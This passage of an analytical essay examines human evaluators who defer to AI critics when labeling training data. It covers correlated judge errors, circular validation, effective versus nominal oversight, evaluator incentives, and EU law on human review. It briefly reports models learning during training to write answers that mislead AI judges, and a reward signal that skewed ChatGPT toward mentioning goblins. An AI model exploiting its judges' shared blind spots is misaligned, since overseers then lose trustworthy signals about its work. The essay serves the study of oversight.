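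As a control, Wang trained the same models with correct labels. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' verdicts were the reason it hadn't improved when trained on them. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct labels, so the verdicts may not be the reason it failed to improve.

One wrong solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted it. An evaluator who repeated the addition would have rejected the solution, but one who deferred to the judge would have endorsed the mistake. Wang's models are tiny by current standards, so the sizes of these changes may not hold for today's models.

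A commercial system has had a similar but harmless problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. One reward signal was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. Many responses that mentioned the creatures ended up in the data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

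An evaluator who reads one answer at a time has no reason to reject it over a single goblin. The problem is visible only in counts over many answers, so even an evaluator who carefully checked every label could have missed it.

### Errors that the critic and the model share

The critic and the model under training are often both language models, and a critic is a poor check on mistakes that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are by

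κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 89%, κ is 0.41. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

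Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

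In another comparison, of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All this evidence is correlational, and the measure of similarity relies on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports, from other data, that more accurate models shared more errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

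Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the reference for judging another's. The judge model marks a wrong answer as right if its own answer was the same, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer was wrong. It therefore overstates the accuracy of weaker models and understates that of stronger ones. If a model in training became more accurate than its judge, it would lose reward for some of its correct answers.

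Adding more AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. If every pair had this correlation, the ten judges would count as about three and a half independent ones under the formula for effective votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals, and the two models trained on the vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

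A model can also learn during training to exploit weaknesses that many judges share. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also misled other AI judges.

People make mistakes too, but Shi and colleagues found that on safety-related tasks, human mistakes overlap less with those of AI models. An evaluator who defers to the critic gives up this advantage. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which suggests that the advantage could be valuable in training labels.

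### Circular validation

A developer might defend the evaluator's deference by pointing out that the critic agrees with human labels 94% of the time. If those humans saw the critic's verdicts before they gave their labels, the figure is partly circular. Let a be the critic's true accuracy, h the evaluator's accuracy when she judges alone, and d the share of outputs on which she simply adopts the critic's verdict. If she judges the rest independently, the critic's score against her labels is

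d + (1 − d)[ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

The table gives this score for a good critic and a poor one, with an evaluator who is right on 75% of outputs when she judges alone.

| Share of outputs on which she defers | Score of a critic that is right on 90% | Score of a critic that is right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 85% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 94% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When she never defers, her own mistakes make the good critic look worse than it is, but it still scores 15 points higher than the poor one. When she defers on 80% of outputs, the gap shrinks to three points. If the developer then shows her the high score as a reason to trust the critic more, she will defer more often and the next score will be even higher.

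Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to return to normal. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

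One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's themes and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five workers had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

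An F1 score of 1 would mean that GPT-4 and the majority matched perfectly. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's annotations were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw Llama's suggestions instead.

The suggestions did not save time, and the workers who saw them reported more confidence in their answers. These workers failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so inattention does not explain the result. The result could also have changed what a researcher concluded from the conversations. Workers without suggestions found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while those who saw plain-text suggestions found 19.

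The experiment shows that agreement with assisted labels is not independent evidence of a model's accuracy. It cannot show that the assisted labels were worse, because people often disagree about which themes an excerpt contains, and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that the workers had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to influence than crowdworkers.

The same circularity can affect the next critic. If a developer trains it on labels from evaluators who deferred to the current critic, it will learn the current critic's mistakes as though people had confirmed them, and it will also score well on held-out labels from the same evaluators. Labels from people who have not seen any critic's verdict avoid this, even if there are only enough of these labels for testing.

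### Training openly on AI feedback

One reply is that learning from an AI system's judgement is fine if that judgement is good. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, does this openly. People write a list of principles, an AI system picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from these choices. No human has to label individual answers for harmlessness.

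Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that AI labels can come close to human ones on some tasks. They trained models on preferences from GPT-4o or from people, and had another AI system compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. For summaries, the model trained on AI labels won 59.2% of the comparisons and the one trained on human labels won 60.2%. For general conversations, the figures were 49.2% and 55.7%, so training on AI labels brought no improvement. Newer AI systems may do better than GPT-4o. The best results, 62.3% for summaries and 58.1% for conversations, came from using AI labels and having people correct likely mistakes in 6% to 7% of the data.

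Training can sometimes succeed without an outside judge. Yue and Vance rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their own earlier attempts agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when those attempts disagreed. On average, this worked as well as training with the correct answers, and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals whose answers they knew. It worked less well for one model on one dataset because that model was often confidently wrong. The researchers needed a sample of questions with known answers to find the right threshold for agreement.

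These results support using AI labels, but they do not justify recording those labels as human. Anyone who later uses a dataset mislabelled in this way to test an AI system, or combines it with the critic's verdicts as a second opinion, will count the same judgement twice. Openly identifying the labels as AI feedback avoids this confusion, but the developer still needs evidence from another source to find out where the AI's judgement is wrong.

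### Principles, training data and audits

Humans can also influence training by writing the principles that the critic applies. One sentence in those principles can change thousands of labels in a consistent direction, and a reward model learns that kind of influence best. The replacement test would miss it, since no one has overridden a label. To measure it, the developer would have to change the principle, run the critic again and see which labels differ.

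The critic still has to interpret the principle. "Respect the user's wishes" does not settle how to answer someone who wants to try a dangerous diet, and the people who wrote the principle will learn how the critic reads it only by examining its verdicts. More precise instructions may not be enough. JEV's maker warns that JEV may read negations and the scope of a rule too literally. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the AI judges that repeated JEV's confident errors did so even when explicitly instructed to heed both. The study could not establish why.

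People may also have shaped the critic through its training data, as OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs for CriticGPT to find. The critic then applies their judgement to programs they never saw, so humans do contribute to the labels. But they did this work before the model under training had learned from the critic, and could not have provided examples of outputs that became common only because the critic rewarded them.

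Audits can look for such changes during training. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. Yue and Vance suggest sorting the critic's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that are probably correct, and sorting the model's refusals the same way afterwards. Their models' accuracy and overall refusal rate had not revealed the loss of the former capitals.

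The timing of an audit matters as much as its sample size. In the example of a critic whose accuracy falls from 97.4% to 75.3%, a random sample of 299 outputs at the start would contain about six of the kind it misjudges. The critic would be wrong on about five of these and about three others, and an auditor might reasonably approve it. Once this kind made up 30% of outputs, a new sample of 299 would contain about 90 of them, and the critic would misjudge about 72. The second audit would expose the problem if the auditors did not themselves defer to the critic, but by then the model under training would already have learned from the wrong labels. OpenAI had known since November 2025 that goblins were becoming more common, but it did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training.

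## Nominal and effective oversight

Auditing the critic and the model under training can reveal wrong labels, but not whether the evaluator who approved them could have noticed the errors, or would have acted if she had. Policymakers and researchers often call for "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight. Whether the evaluator provides it depends on what oversight is supposed to achieve.

### Three accounts of oversight

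On the simplest account, the best oversight is whatever arrangement produces the most accurate labels. This is appealing because people who use the trained model benefit from correct labels whoever gave them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by its results, in their case how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the AI system fails, detect and override its errors, or know when to rely on it well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

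Few human–AI pairs seem to outperform their better member. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If accuracy is all that matters, a developer with a good critic should often remove the human evaluator. That may be a sensible way to get good labels, but no person would then be overseeing the critic. Gaube and colleagues avoid this result because their definition also requires people to monitor the system deliberately and intervene when necessary.

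On a second account, a human oversees the critic if she would change the outcome when the critic is wrong. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior chooses among projects that a subordinate may know more about. If she has not found out which projects are good, and his interests are close enough to hers, she does best to accept his proposal. She keeps formal authority, but he has real authority because he has the information.

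Like the superior, an evaluator who approves the critic's verdicts without reading the outputs has the right to decide every label, but the critic's verdicts determine them all. An evaluator with hundreds of outputs to finish by the evening faces both overload and urgency, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* lists among the factors that affect subordinates' real authority.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles for a human evaluator. She is a "gate" if no label can appear without her approval, and a "switch" if the process runs without her but she can step in to change or stop it. They argue that oversight requires a switch, because a gate can approve everything. An absence of overrides doesn't prove that oversight is nominal, since someone who watches closely and rightly leaves every output alone is still overseeing if she would have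 stopped a bad one.

Effective oversight requires that an evaluator have the power to change outcomes and that her decisions depend on whether the critic is wrong. An evaluator who contradicted every verdict would correct all of the critic's mistakes but also overturn all of its correct verdicts.

On a third account, a human must have the authority to decide and must answer for the decision, however accurate it is. This idea is prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics fear a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody is responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of when people control such a system and are therefore responsible for what it does. Its "tracing" condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and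 their own moral responsibility for its effects. Its "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the people who are meant to control it. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking moves the emphasis away from causal intervention. A critic that reliably applied principles written by people might therefore satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody overrode a label.

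Human authority matters most when accuracy cannot settle the question, such as when the label is meant to record which answer the evaluator prefers. But an employer can also make someone answerable for errors she had no real chance to prevent. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a risk only if she has the power to affect it, knows enough about the situation and is in control of her own actions. On this view, an evaluator who gets ten seconds for a forty-page document is not responsible for an error she misses, even though the label carries her name, because she does not know enough about the situation.

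People in such a position may sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

The second account fits best if the evaluator's job is to catch the critic's mistakes. On this account, oversight is effective if a human would change enough of the outcomes that matter were the critic wrong. It is nominal if a human formally has the final say but would not change those outcomes. The other accounts remain relevant because the harm from wrong labels determines which outcomes matter, and an evaluator without authority cannot change any of them.

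### Four evaluators with the same agreement rate

Suppose four evaluators each agree with their critic on 98% of outputs. Maria checks every verdict and nearly always finds it right. Paul never looks at the outputs, but he changes one verdict in fifty at random so that he appears attentive. Ines checks a random tenth of the verdicts and accepts the rest. Tom skims everything and objects only to gross errors, such as approving an answer in the wrong language.

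Let w be the share of the critic's verdicts that are wrong, e the share of those wrong verdicts that the evaluator overturns, and f the share of correct verdicts that she overturns. Her agreement rate is

1 − we − (1 − w)f

Many combinations of w, e and f give 98%. The table shows one for each evaluator, assuming that a fifth of the critic's errors are gross and that nobody makes a mistake when they actually check.

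| Evaluator | Critic's verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts overturned | Agreement | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 2% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Paul | 10% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 88.4% |
| Ines | 20% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 82% |
| Tom | 10% | 20% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

A developer who doesn't know how accurate each critic is cannot tell these four apart by how often they agree with their critics. Suppose all four use the same critic, which is wrong on 20% of outputs. Maria agrees with it only 80% of the time, and all her labels are still correct. Paul and Ines still agree with it 98% of the time, but only 78.8% of his labels and 82% of hers are correct. Tom agrees with it on 96% of outputs, and 84% of his labels are correct. A manager who took disagreement as a sign of poor work would question Maria first.

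When the critic is wrong on only 2% of outputs, it matters much less who does the job. Maria's labels are 100% correct, Tom's 98.4%, Ines's 98.2% and Paul's 96.1%, compared with 98% for the critic alone. If the developer only cares about current accuracy, two extra percentage points may not justify Maria's salary. But the critic can become less accurate as training changes the outputs, and if Maria has gone, nobody will notice.

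Ines corrects only a tenth of the critic's errors herself, but she may still provide effective oversight. Suppose the critic starts mislabelling 20% of 10,000 outputs. Ines checks 1,000 of them and finds about 200 errors, so she knows that many of the other 9,000 labels are wrong too. If she can stop the labelling and have those outputs reviewed before anyone trains on them, nearly all the wrong labels can be corrected. If she can only correct the outputs she checks, about 1,800 wrong labels remain. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system.

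Whether Tom's oversight is effective depends on which errors matter. Skimming may be enough if the critic's subtle mistakes are harmless. But if the critic approves answers that cite invented sources, the model under training can learn to invent more sources, and Tom will let them all through.

Paul has formal authority, and his employer can hold him to account. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, he is also morally responsible for the errors if he has enough time and knowledge to find them, since he could have read the outputs. For oversight to be effective, they also require that the person intends to do the job properly, and Paul does not. So a human can be fully answerable for the labels while the critic decides them.

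Checking also introduces errors, because most evaluators mistakenly overturn some correct verdicts. Suppose a critic is wrong on 2% of outputs and an evaluator overturns half of its wrong verdicts, which corrects 1% of all labels. If she also overturns 3% of its correct verdicts, overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 96.1%. The final labels are less accurate than the critic's, even though she is a real check on it. The developer can keep this check by sending her objections to a specialist for review instead of using them as final labels. The specialist would have to review about 4% of the outputs.

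### Auditing the evaluator

A developer can find out more by hiding the critic's verdict from the evaluator on a random sample of outputs. With reference labels for this sample and for a similar one where the evaluator saw the verdict, the developer can compare the share of the critic's errors that the evaluator catches in each. Suppose Paul, an evaluator, catches 60% of the critic's errors when he can't see the verdict, but only 2% when he can. He is then able to oversee the critic but isn't doing so. If he does no better than chance without the verdict, he needs training or the developer needs a different evaluator.

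Blind ratings are harder to interpret when an evaluator has long worked with the same critic. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient has gradually been shaped by a warning system's predictions.

 

Her judgement then depends partly on the system even when she overrides it. An evaluator's blind ratings may likewise reflect what she has learned from the critic, so the developer should compare them with ratings from people who have never used it.

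A more direct test is to mix wrong verdicts into the evaluator's ordinary work without announcing them, using outputs with known reference labels. If 25 of these errors are gross and 25 are subtle, Maria should overturn all 50 and Tom the 25 gross ones. Ines should overturn about five, spread over both kinds, and Paul about one. The developer could distinguish Ines from Paul more reliably with a log of which outputs each of them opened. The developer must also count how often evaluators overturn correct verdicts, or someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Afterwards, the developer has to remove the planted verdicts from the training data.

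A test with planted errors can mislead if those errors are easier to spot than the critic's own, or so frequent that evaluators start to expect them. The developer should therefore include real errors that were discovered later, and repeat the test over time, because an evaluator who passes in her first week may fail six months later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own studies that people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

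Recorded reasons are another kind of evidence. Maria can write that a program fails on an empty list, and an auditor can run it to check. Paul can only write something general or copy the critic. But if evaluators must give reasons only when they override, overriding takes more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output pass when they cannot explain their objection well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also requiring a reason for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. The auditor still has to compare the reasons with the outputs, since the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' study produced convincing tables of checks for wrong verdicts.

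The developer should also find out what happens to an override after the evaluator enters it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If a data-cleaning program discards every label that contradicts a confident critic, Maria's option to correct the critic is a pseudo-option. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. The replacement test partly does this by counting the labels that overrides changed, but it cannot show what the evaluator would do with a worse critic.

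None of these measures works well as a target. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests monitoring correction rates and review times, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Paul, for example, could raise his correction rate by changing more verdicts at random.

### Why a capable evaluator accepts a worse verdict

Paul may be lazy, but an evaluator can also stop checking because her pay makes it the sensible thing to do. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. An evaluator sees the AI's verdict and either accepts it or works out her own answer. She earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working it out costs her λ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she is right with probability P_H, she does at least as well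 by accepting when

P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β ≥ P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

which simplifies to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a labeler is right on 80% of some kind of output and the critic is right on 70%. She earns 10 cents for a correct label, loses 10 cents for a wrong one, and spends 3 cents' worth of time when she judges for herself. A correct label leaves her 20 cents better off than a wrong one, so judging for herself is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 3/20, or 15 percentage points. She therefore accepts any verdict that is at least 65% likely to be right, including the critic's, even though she knows her own would be more likely to be right.

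She would judge for herself only if the reward and penalty together came to more than 30 cents, assuming her employer checks every label. If the employer checks one in twenty, the total would have to exceed $6. She has no reason to consider the harm a wrong label does to people who later use the model, unless she cares about them for other reasons.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for correct answers that people work out themselves. It cancels the effect of effort when θ = λ/P_H, which is 3.75 cents in this example. They tested bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence,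 plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
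| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced open acceptance of the AI's answers. Some of this reduction was superficial, since many participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer. They may sometimes have reached that answer independently, but several said they did this to collect the bonus. If a developer paid evaluators for independent judgements in this way, the database would record more independent judgements than the evaluators had made.

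The effect on accuracy is less certain. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point overall and by about seven points on the images where humans outperform the AI. These effects are small relative to the differences between participants, at 0.09 and 0.25 standard deviations. Effects of that size would not normally be statistically significant with 60 people in each group, but Holstein and colleagues report that they are, using tests that give participants different weights. The result needs repeating, ideally with evaluators who do this work every day.

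Because checking takes effort, a more accurate critic can also lead to less accurate labels. Suppose a correct label is worth 1 unit to the evaluator, and she counts the effort of checking a verdict as a loss of 0.05. When she checks, she finds 60% of the critic's errors and introduces no new ones. If the critic is right on 90% of outputs, checking gains her 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on average, so she checks, and 96% of the labels are correct. If the developer then improves the critic to 95%, checking gains her only 0.03, so she stops, and the share of correct labels falls to 95%.

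Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this problem from the employer's side. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages him to show initiative. With an AI critic, only the human needs this encouragement. Athey and colleagues show that an employer who wants the human to make an effort is more likely to leave the decision to her, and may invest less in making the AI reliable or adopt an AI that may be biased. An account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger that people will stop making an effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

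However, deliberately keeping a critic weak is an inefficient way to keep the evaluator attentive. In the example above, the developer could instead use the better critic and double the value of a correct label to the evaluator. Her gain from checking would again be 0.06, and 98% of the labels would be correct. A weaker critic makes more sense if the developer cannot observe or reward good checking.

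In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) also account for differences between workers. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI and accept the result unchecked. A small change in ability can make her switch abruptly between these options. A worker who is good at finding the AI's errors tends to check, and her employer benefits. One who is bad at it may accept the AI's work unchecked, even though she would have done the task better herself.

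This can happen abruptly, as in their illustrative example. A worker succeeds at 75% of tasks, gains 8 units from each success and loses 6 from each failure. Doing a task herself subtracts 1.25 units, and she cannot detect the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she expects 3.25 units from doing the task and 3.10 from handing it over, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 67%, she expects 3.38 from handing it over, so she switches. The success rate then drops from 75% to 67%, and the expected value to her employer, who gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, falls from 7.5 to about 5.4.

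Huang and colleagues also estimate their model's quantities for one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI, and took about a third less time with its help. The AI by itself got every finding right in 14. From these figures, they estimate that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The differences are too small to establish anything about this clinician, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model. They also find that employers can encourage checking by rewarding it where they can observe it. Employers have to observe the checking itself, not just a claim to have done it, as the participants who collected bonuses for copying the AI's answer show.

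Sometimes an evaluator declines to step in even when there is no penalty for doing so. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, but its human operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. She values the lift at −840 units if there is danger and 430 if there is not, so she expects an average gain of 49 and lets the robot go ahead. If the robot asked for review only when it had detected danger, and she knew this, she would know from the request to stop it. Higher pay would not help her, because she lacks information that only the robot has.

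### Where the law draws the line

European law has had to distinguish real human decisions from formal ones in areas such as credit and hiring. The same difficulty arises when people label chatbot answers for training, though the law would not normally cover them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If this rule were read literally, a company could escape it by having an employee approve every automated recommendation.

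The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A court must therefore consider how much the score influences the result, not only who has the formal right to decide.

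Measuring that influence is harder. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, which is a kind of agreement rate. A bank whose staff investigated every application and found the scores reliable could have much the same rate as one whose staff never opened a file. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of what the staff did when a score was wrong.

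Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the second account of oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22, because an employee who approves everything may satisfy the wording of Article 22 without overseeing effectively.

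People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of a system's errors that an overseer must catch. Baum and Laux think such thresholds are difficult to set because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. A provider could still measure the share for its own system by planting errors and counting how many the overseers stop.
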